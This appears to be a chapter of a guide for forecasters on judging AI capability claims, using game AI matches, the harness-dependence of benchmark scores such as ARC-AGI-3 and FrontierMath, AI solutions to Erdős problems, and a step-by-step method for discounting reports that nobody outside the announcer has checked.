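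On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. If so, these events don't add to the count of injury crashes, but they are evidence about whether the cars can recognize an unusual situation on a freeway and respond properly without human help. The pause therefore doesn't refute the 82% figure, which in turn doesn't address the regulator's concern.

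### Where each case falls

The Air Force story is missing from this table because no system ran.

| Case | Chose the goal | Chose among attempts | Supervised live | Stepped in | Repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 in Libya | People | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |
| Devin's Upwork video | People | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor's browser | People | People could, between runs | People could stop a run | Nobody steered the main run, according to Lin | Disputed |
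| Moltbook's viral posts | Often unknown | People, by sharing the strangest | Unknown | People could post directly | Not applicable |
| Tesla at launch, June 2025 | Passenger | Not applicable | Employee in the car | Employee could stop the car | Unknown |
| Waymo | Passenger | Not applicable | Nobody in the car | Remote workers, when asked | Staff collect stranded cars |

The companies and people involved could fill in many of the unknown entries. Cognition should know how many jobs Devin tried, and Cursor should know who typed the instructions behind each repair. The drones' operators in Libya knew whether they pressed a button. If the announcer has the relevant record but doesn't release it, forecasters should assume the more modest version of the claim.

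## Check the conditions behind a game victory or a test score

When people dispute an AI's game victory or test score, they usually dispute the conditions, such as how fast the machine could act, how much it could see, or which people it outscored. They seldom dispute the score itself. Researchers can often change the disputed condition and repeat the contest, and doing so has settled several of these arguments. The problems in the older game cases below also affect the test scores that companies publish today.

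### AlphaZero's two matches against Stockfish

In December 2017, David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind posted *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Many headlines added that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, but most didn't mention that it used about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the practice games.

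Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Chess.com that the result wasn't very meaningful because of the match settings. Both programs got a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard on getting it to spend more time on the moves that need it. The version of Stockfish was also a year old and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analyzed, which Romstad considered far too little. Other critics complained that Stockfish had no library of opening moves.

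The team changed most of these conditions for the final paper, which *Science* published in December 2018. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against a version with an opening library.

The milestone therefore held up, but by a smaller margin. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero took 64% of the points in 2017 and about 57% in 2018. Its lead on Elo, the chess rating scale, fell from about 100 points to about 52. Longer games may explain some of that drop, since strong programs tend to draw more often when they have more time. The second match also did not resolve an objection about hardware. AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and there is no neutral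 way to decide what amounts of each are equivalent.

Romstad's objections were sound, and in 2017 they justified distrusting the size of the win. But they gave little reason to expect Stockfish to win a fairer match.

### AlphaStar's eyes and hands

In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to nil. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, so speed and attention matter as well as strategy.

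AlphaStar had an advantage in both what it could see and how fast it could act. People have to move the camera to see different parts of the map, while AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units at once. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Critics answered that the average was the wrong measure, because in battles AlphaStar's rate could exceed 1,000 for a few seconds with hardly a wasted click, whereas a fast human player's total includes a lot of redundant clicking.

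DeepMind had also trained a version that had to use the camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. He repeatedly landed a few units at the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time it brought its whole army back to deal with them. One game against an agent with about a week of training is poor evidence of how much the camera mattered. In DeepMind's internal tests, the camera version had been nearly as strong as the version without that requirement.

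Better evidence came that October, when Oriol Vinyals, Igor Babuschkin and colleagues published *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. AlphaStar now used the in-game camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, which ruled out the most extreme bursts. It played anonymously against people on the game's European servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

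AlphaStar's StarCraft matches in January could be taken to show that AI had overtaken the best human players. The October result supported a weaker claim about skill, because Grandmaster, though the game's top league, includes many people who would lose to a world champion. But the October result covered more of the game. The January matches took place on a single map and used only one of the three "races", which have different units and call for different strategies. By October, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster with all three races, on the maps that people were using. A forecaster who had recorded only that AI had beaten StarCraft would have missed both changes.

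### Go-Explore and the saved game

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps. It was notoriously hard for reinforcement learning because a program pressing buttons at random almost never scores a point, so it has nothing to learn from. In November 2018, Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at Uber AI Labs announced that their algorithm, Go-Explore, had "solved" the game. It averaged over 400,000 points, compared with about 11,000 for the best earlier algorithms.

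Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there. The dispute was about the step of going back, in which it restored a saved copy of the whole game. Earlier algorithms had to play from the start every time. After finding a good route this way, Go-Explore trained a second program to follow the route from the beginning, and that program earned the reported score.

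Other researchers also objected that the final test was too predictable. A common safeguard called "sticky actions" makes the game randomly repeat the previous button press a quarter of the time, so that a program can't succeed by memorizing a sequence. The team added this safeguard and reported an average of more than 650,000 points in a January 2019 preprint. But people had told this version to keep track of things such as the explorer's position and keys. Without that help, the average was about 43,000.

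*First return, then explore* (*Nature*, 2021) reports results for a version that never reloads a saved game and instead learns to walk back to each place. With sticky actions on throughout and the same kind of human help, it averaged nearly 98,000 points. The milestone was still reached without saved games, though with a much lower score than the most publicized ones.

Whether reloading is unfair depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. The original method could be useful to engineers who train a robot in a simulator, because they can reset the simulator as often as they like. A robot that learns in somebody's kitchen can't return to an earlier state after a mistake, such as breaking a plate.

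### Go programs that lose to amateurs

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and a few years later free programs such as KataGo were far stronger than any person. In November 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses, and that it usually beat KataGo.

The first version of the attack on KataGo won by getting it to end the game too early. The computer scoring rules then counted stray stones that human players would have agreed were dead, so KataGo lost games that most Go players would have said it had won. Many players dismissed the result as a technicality.

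The researchers then found an exploit that doesn't depend on scoring. In the later version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. People can learn the exploit too. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

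The attacking program loses to amateurs, and KataGo remains far better than people in ordinary games. A program can therefore be superhuman against opponents who play normally and still lose badly to someone who has studied its mistakes. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tried three defenses, including training on examples of the attack. Some stopped the known exploits, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

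AlphaGo's victory over Lee stands, since nobody has replayed that match and DeepMind retired the program in 2017. But the meaning of "superhuman" has narrowed. The word was accurate for forecasting who would win a tournament, but badly misleading for forecasting how well a system would perform against someone trying to exploit its weaknesses.

### Which people GPT-4 beat on the bar exam

Test scores also depend on conditions. A published result can change with the comparison group, the harness, the computing budget or the version tested, even when the model's name stays the same. The best-known problem with a comparison group concerns GPT-4. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it said GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for new lawyers in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

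GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. Its percentile depends on which test-takers it is ranked against. According to Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), the reported 90th percentile seemed to come from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates take it in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing, so February scores are lower on average. Martínez's percentile estimates against other groups are much lower.

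| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| July test takers in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The claim that it passed mostly stands, because its score of 298 is well above the passing mark in the states that use this exam. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay score because the graders hadn't followed the official procedure.

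The claim compared GPT-4 with test takers, who include people who fail and don't become lawyers, so it didn't support the strong reading that GPT-4 was better than nine lawyers out of ten. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall and well below average on essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work. A forecaster interested in whether AI would take over legal work needed the last row of the table, but OpenAI had published something like the first row.

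### Which o3 took the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. No other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and within days Epoch ran its own test, in which the model scored about 10%.

Epoch said the results might differ because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing per problem, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou added that the released o3 was more optimized for speed and everyday use than the version demonstrated in December, and that this could affect benchmark results. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs separate reasoning tests, also said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December.

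So two models had the same name, and they probably had different computing budgets too. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the score came from "aggressive" computing settings, and the company's chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch later measured. But most people remembered 25%, and many assumed it described the product they would be able to buy. Epoch had disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. That was a good reason to want an outside measurement, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two scores.

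Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the 15-point difference came from the model, the budget, the harness or the problems without runs that changed one condition at a time. The December figure was the better guide to what the best laboratory system could do at any price, but anyone predicting what customers could do in the spring should have used a figure near 10%.

Both figures are now far out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. But launch scores still change after publication. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Fortune compared archived copies of that post and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from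 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so a reader using it to compare products would have made the same mistake as with o3.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the harness, the run and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a particular stage of training). That reasonably explains small changes, but not a doubled score.

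### What the harness remembers

The largest recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. A player sees a grid of colored squares, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The fewer actions the player needs compared with people, the higher the score.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps partly private. OpenAI's engineers were puzzled because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness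 also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings. The model could keep its reasoning, and the software summarized the record when it grew too long, a process known as compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Another team got a much higher score with the same model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and then use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. That figure is harder to interpret because the team reran any game that scored below 80% with more reasoning and kept the better result, and because anybody can practice on the public games while designing a harness. Even so, a single model had scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games in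 one summer.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by defending its plain harness, saying that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI would reply that a common interface can still suit some models better than others, and that hardly anyone uses its models with their memory switched off. Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize eventually published both kinds of score.

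### One model, two verified scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The "Standard" harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

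OpenAI's launch post gave only the higher figure in its opening summary. TNW says the comparison that spread was 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, with no change of harness.

The computing budget also had an effect. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses. Four of those levels show the pattern. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

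| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

On the standard harness, the best score also cost the least, presumably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. "More computing" could therefore mean more reasoning per move or a higher total cost, and here more reasoning came with a lower cost. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. GPT-6 Astra did far better with its memory on and its reasoning effort set to none than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

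In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3% on the standard harness. ARC Prize verified both results, so neither corrects the other, and they lead to different rankings.

| Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
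| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads by about eleven points when every model uses the same plain interface, and OpenAI's leads by about two when each model uses its own interface. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, put Fable 5.2's standard score at 79%, which would leave the order unchanged.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary page covering many models, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It lists a standard score for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) but an adapter score for GPT-6 (99.95%), so a forecaster who drew a trend line through these scores would be mixing results from different test conditions.

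The comparison with people also depends on which people are counted. A score of 100% means matching the human baseline on every level, and ARC Prize set that baseline at the median number of actions among only the people who finished the level. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. "Humans score 100%" and "the average person scores 48%" can therefore both be true. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score falls between them, but it comes from a different set of games.

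### Which score to use for which forecast

The standard score suits forecasts about which company's model will do best under identical conditions, or how quickly models are improving without special support. OpenAI's models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November on the standard harness, so there is still room to measure progress. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that forecasters can't use them to tell a slightly better model from a much better one.

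Forecasts of what developers can build should use the adapter score. OpenAI's settings are documented features that any paying customer can switch on, and people who use an AI system at work won't usually care whether its memory comes from the model or the software around it. The adapter result should also count for more in forecasts about whether AI can do a task at all, because success with one good harness is enough to show that it can. A forecasting question that mentions only "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could resolve either way.

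The gap between the two scores is also worth forecasting. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30. If later models close the gap on the standard harness, they will have learned to keep good enough notes to do without the extra memory. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can, should be able to solve the games without that memory.

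Neither score is strong evidence of how well a system would do open-ended work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize wrote of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Forecasts about whether an AI system could run a business or a research project for a month need evidence from tasks where the goal can change partway through and nobody has written down what counts as success.

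## Check whether the correction or the doubt is itself out of date

A correction can be accurate when it is written and out of date within a week. After OpenAI withdrew its October 2025 posts, skeptics were right that GPT-5 had mostly found old solutions to Erdős problems. They were right again at Christmas, when the first supposedly autonomous solution turned out to be in a 1977 paper. Anyone who reviewed the evidence carefully on January 5, 2026 would have concluded that no AI system was known to have solved an open Erdős problem by itself, but by the next day one had done so.

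The conclusion may already have been wrong on January 5. Aletheia had produced its four new results in December, but Google DeepMind's team didn't publish them until late January. Anyone who says that no AI has done something can judge only from public results.

### Problem 728

The problem that changed the situation concerns factorials. The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős asked how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. As he worded it, the question is easy to answer, because very large values of a and b make the gap as big as one likes.

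Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate behind the Christmas claim, posted a proof on January 4. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary prose, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that people on Bloom's forum agreed the proof answered only one reading of a vague question and counted it as a partial result. On January 5 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they had settled on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on January 6.

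The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so k is the gap. It then uses a theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer, which relates the prime factors of certain products to the number of carries when m is added to itself in base 2, base 3, base 5 and so on. The proof counts the values of m that produce too few carries in some base, or that lie just below a number divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. There are too few of these values to fill a long range of numbers, so some m must work. The gap can be about any fixed multiple of the logarithm of n.

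Lean settled whether the proof was valid. Some people thought Barreto had passed a human's mathematical observation to the model, but Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched that the model had produced the result autonomously. KoishiChan, a forum user who had found old solutions behind earlier AI claims, searched the literature and found none for this problem.

There was less literature to find than usual because, as Tao pointed out, Erdős had misformulated the problem and people had reconstructed the intended version only in the previous few months. The method wasn't very new. Carl Pomerance proposed extending an earlier paper to this problem with a lemma identical to one in Sothanaphan's write-up. By January 11 AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, but people soon noticed that modified versions of the same argument solve both, so the three solutions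 relied on roughly one idea.

These qualifications narrow the result but don't restore the conclusion of January 5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* also described a database in which only 1 to 2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded. That corrects the idea that AI could solve most of them, but a system that solved 1% of 650 open problems would still solve six or seven.

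### The unit distance problem

In January it was mostly true that AI could solve only obscure Erdős problems, using standard techniques. This was a common objection by spring, but it became harder to defend when Liam Price, an amateur who had worked with Barreto, got a solution to problem 1196 from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the problem had eluded some prominent mathematicians, and the model seemed to have used a new method.

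Some people had even assumed that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. To correct them, on April 16 Bloom published a list of ten important problems, including the unit distance problem. Bloom thought AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them, but "did not expect this to happen just one month later".

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős used a carefully scaled square grid to get about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of n and a fixed δ > 0.

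Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. To get more pairs, mathematicians would normally keep this number system and use more primes. The model instead fixed the set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, whose points form grids in many dimensions. Projecting part of such a grid onto the plane gives the arrangement.

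This time OpenAI had outsiders check the work before announcing it. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had both worked on the October literature search, sent the proof to Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number theory and soon convinced himself that it was correct. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), released with the announcement, Litt, Bloom and seven others published a shorter proof that they had verified themselves. TechCrunch noted in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* that Bloom had also corrected the October claim.

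Several criticisms remained:

- Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, wrote that the AI's paper didn't properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Mathematicians would assume that a person who left out such references hadn't known about them, but they can't assume this of a model trained on much of the literature.
- Wood also noted that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and didn't give the number of failures.
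- Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. People had also used Codex to improve the exposition of the proof.
- A counterexample may require less insight than a proof. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misunderstood and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof.

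None of these affects whether the result is correct. Wood also believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. That is plausible but hard to test. Their coauthor Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one and made no progress.

Later revisions were mostly upward. The first proof gave no value for δ. One choice of numbers in the companion paper gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and a refinement by Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who verified the proof, gives 0.014. Quanta Magazine reports that within days mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems. In September, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described a harness in which an older public model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, arrived at the same central approach without internet access. The resulting 22-page draft is weaker evidence than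 the verified proof, and the people who ran the harness already knew that a counterexample existed. Still, it suggests that the ability wasn't limited to one unreleased model.

Gowers's distinction between proofs and counterexamples didn't last long as a limit on AI. In August, according to an update to *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), he was still trying to explain why the most notable AI results tended to be examples or counterexamples. Soon afterward, Adamczewski and Bloom reported in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra had solved five of their 68 hard problems, three of them with proofs. One proof settled the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which concerns every graph with enough edges, so no single example could have established it. Bloom had previously criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, but in this paper he and Adamczewski call the solutions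 to the unit distance problem and two other famous ones "a watershed moment".

### Old models in new papers

Academic studies that find AI performs poorly can be out of date by the time they appear, because publication is slow and researchers often test cheap or old models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure the delay in *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May; the figures here come from the September version. They searched a database of scholarly work for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used an AI model to sort the 112,303 candidates, and 18,574 met their criteria, mainly that the paper had tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding.

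They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each paper, they compared the strongest model it tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

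The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers state when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because the estimated dates for other papers are too late on average, or because researchers who record the date are also more likely to use current models. By either figure, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one available.

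They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts, give or take about five points, state conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A news story or policy document can therefore report that AI can't diagnose patients when the study found only that one inexpensive model failed at diagnosis. Papers often omit the models' settings too, and only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

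*Frontier Lag* doesn't show that these conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, which might have failed too. But someone who cites such a paper against a new capability report should first check which model it tested and when.

### Forecasts that came in low

Doubts about future progress can also be too strong. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected a score of about 52% by 2025, which was high enough to startle Steinhardt. Models reached about 50% in June 2022.

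Steinhardt (2022) reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. The results on both tests fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts, so the forecasters had been too confident as well as too low. In a follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt added that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. The forecasts missed by less on the contest's two questions about recognizing images and video.

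Later forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey about 2025, and the table compares that survey's results with the contest's first-year results.

| Test | Forecast for | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
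| Cybench (hacking) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the first estimate of the forecasters' error was too small. These five rows don't show that forecasts of AI are always too low, since the FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right.

That forecast also involved a claim that shrank while the trend continued. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, before OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% in December 2024, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than that. Forecasters who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. The o3 that customers could use was much weaker, so people had good reason to lower their estimate of the product. But anyone who responded by returning to the earlier forecasts would have greatly underestimated the end-of-year score.

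### Revising a claim and revising a trend

Forecasters can believe in a milestone that was never reached, as many people did in October 2025, or dismiss a real trend because some of the reports about it were false. To avoid both mistakes, they need separate estimates of whether a particular report is true and how soon the milestone will actually be reached.

When a report proves wrong, the first estimate should fall to nearly zero, and the second should return to about its earlier level. The second might reasonably drop a little further, because a company eager to announce a solved problem would probably have announced a real one if it had one. But this is evidence about what OpenAI could do in October, and AI solved problem 728 less than three months later.

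A poor record is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it loses most of its relevance once independent people have checked the claim. Some people argue that AI companies have overclaimed so often that one should disbelieve whatever they announce, and this has some force when a claim rests on the announcer's word. Barreto wrote at Christmas of having "fallen for this twice now", so it was reasonable to doubt the novelty of the next proof until someone had searched the literature. But that proof held up twelve days after the Christmas claim failed, and anyone who had ignored it because of Barreto's record would have missed the event. By May the evidence for the unit distance result included a proof that any specialist could read, so OpenAI's reputation no longer mattered much.

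General disbelief is an even worse guide to timing. False announcements don't slow down research. A run of them can mean that many people are trying and some are getting close, or only that there is money or attention to be had, so the number of announcements is a poor measure of progress. Repeated tests under the same conditions are a better one. For example, OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose so fast in the summer of 2026 that a doubt based on the July result was badly out of date by September.

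A statement that AI can't do something may become false as soon as a new model comes out, but a complaint that a company hasn't disclosed its failures or credited earlier work stays valid until the company does so.

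## Decide how much to discount a report that has not yet been checked

Forecasters often have to estimate how likely a report is to hold up on the day it comes out, before anyone outside the company has read the proof or repeated the test. A discount is the amount by which they lower their belief in the report to allow for later revisions. A machine-checked proof deserves a smaller discount than a promotional video, though many people apply the same one to everything a company announces. The procedure below builds the discount from the separate claims in a report.

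1. Write down the strong reading, then cut it back to the part that the forecast depends on. If it doesn't matter whether the AI worked alone, leave autonomy out.
2. Split what remains into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold. For a proof, these might be that it is correct, that a correct proof answers the intended problem, and that a correct answer to the intended problem is new.
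3. Choose a reference class for each step, meaning a set of similar past cases, and find how often the step held.
4. Multiply the rates.
5. When someone completes a check, replace the rate for that step and multiply again.

### From 200 answers to four new results

Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems is unusual because it gives a rate for every step. Of the 200 answers that Feng and colleagues graded, 63 were correct, 13 of those addressed the intended problem, and 4 of those 13 were new.

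63/200 × 13/63 × 4/13 = 4/200 = 2%

The numbers in the middle cancel because each step starts with the answers left after the previous one. A common mistake is to measure every step against the full 200, which gives 63/200 × 13/200 × 4/200, or about 0.04%. This counts the same failures several times.

The same figures show how far each check should raise the estimate.

| What people know about one of the answers | Chance that it is a new result |
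|---|---|
| The AI verifier passed it | 4 of 200, or 2% |
| Mathematicians also found it correct | 4 of 63, or 6% |
| It also answers the intended problem | 4 of 13, or 31% |

The second row shows, surprisingly, that even after experts had confirmed a proof was valid, the odds were about 15 to 1 against its being a new answer to the right question. A forecaster who took the experts' confirmation as final would have been wrong nearly every time.

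The 2% is also easy to misuse, because it is the rate of new results among only those answers that the verifier passed and people managed to grade. As a share of all 700 problems the agent was given, the four new results come to 0.6%. Two of the four solved only part of the problem, so counting only full solutions halves both figures.

Splitting a claim into too many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and cautious people rarely give any single step more than 90%. Three or four steps are usually enough. It also helps to compare the combined probability with the share of similar reports that proved correct as a whole, if that share is known.

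### Claims that companies had already chosen to publish

A figure of 2% would be much too low for most announced results, because the announcer has usually discarded many of the wrong answers first. In February 2026 OpenAI thought that six of its First Proof answers were probably correct, and six days after posting them it gave up on one. The other five seem to have held up. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) still put the number that experts judged correct at about five.

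The October release of 722 manuscripts looks better still, since OpenAI had withdrawn only three of them a day later, as Retraction Watch reported.

| Claims | Left standing | Time allowed for checking | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's graded answers | 4 of 200 (2%) | About two months | Wrong, not the intended problem, or not new |
| Aletheia's results that the first public version of the paper called new and autonomous | 4 of 5 (80%) | Late January to February 5 | Someone had found the solution earlier |
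| First Proof answers that OpenAI thought were probably correct | 5 of 6 (83%) | Six days | OpenAI stopped believing the proof |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | 719 of 722 (99.6%) | One day | OpenAI withdrew the manuscript |

The first two rows describe the same run of the same agent. The rate rises from 2% to 80% because the second row counts only what was left after DeepMind's mathematicians had rejected nearly everything. So the first thing to ask about a new report is how much the announcer checked before publishing, which matters more than the name of the model.

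*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results in the October manuscripts came with a complete Lean certificate. Those results needed almost no discount for correctness, but a wrong sign could still have gone unnoticed in the other 216 or so. All 372 needed some discount for the later steps, because as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

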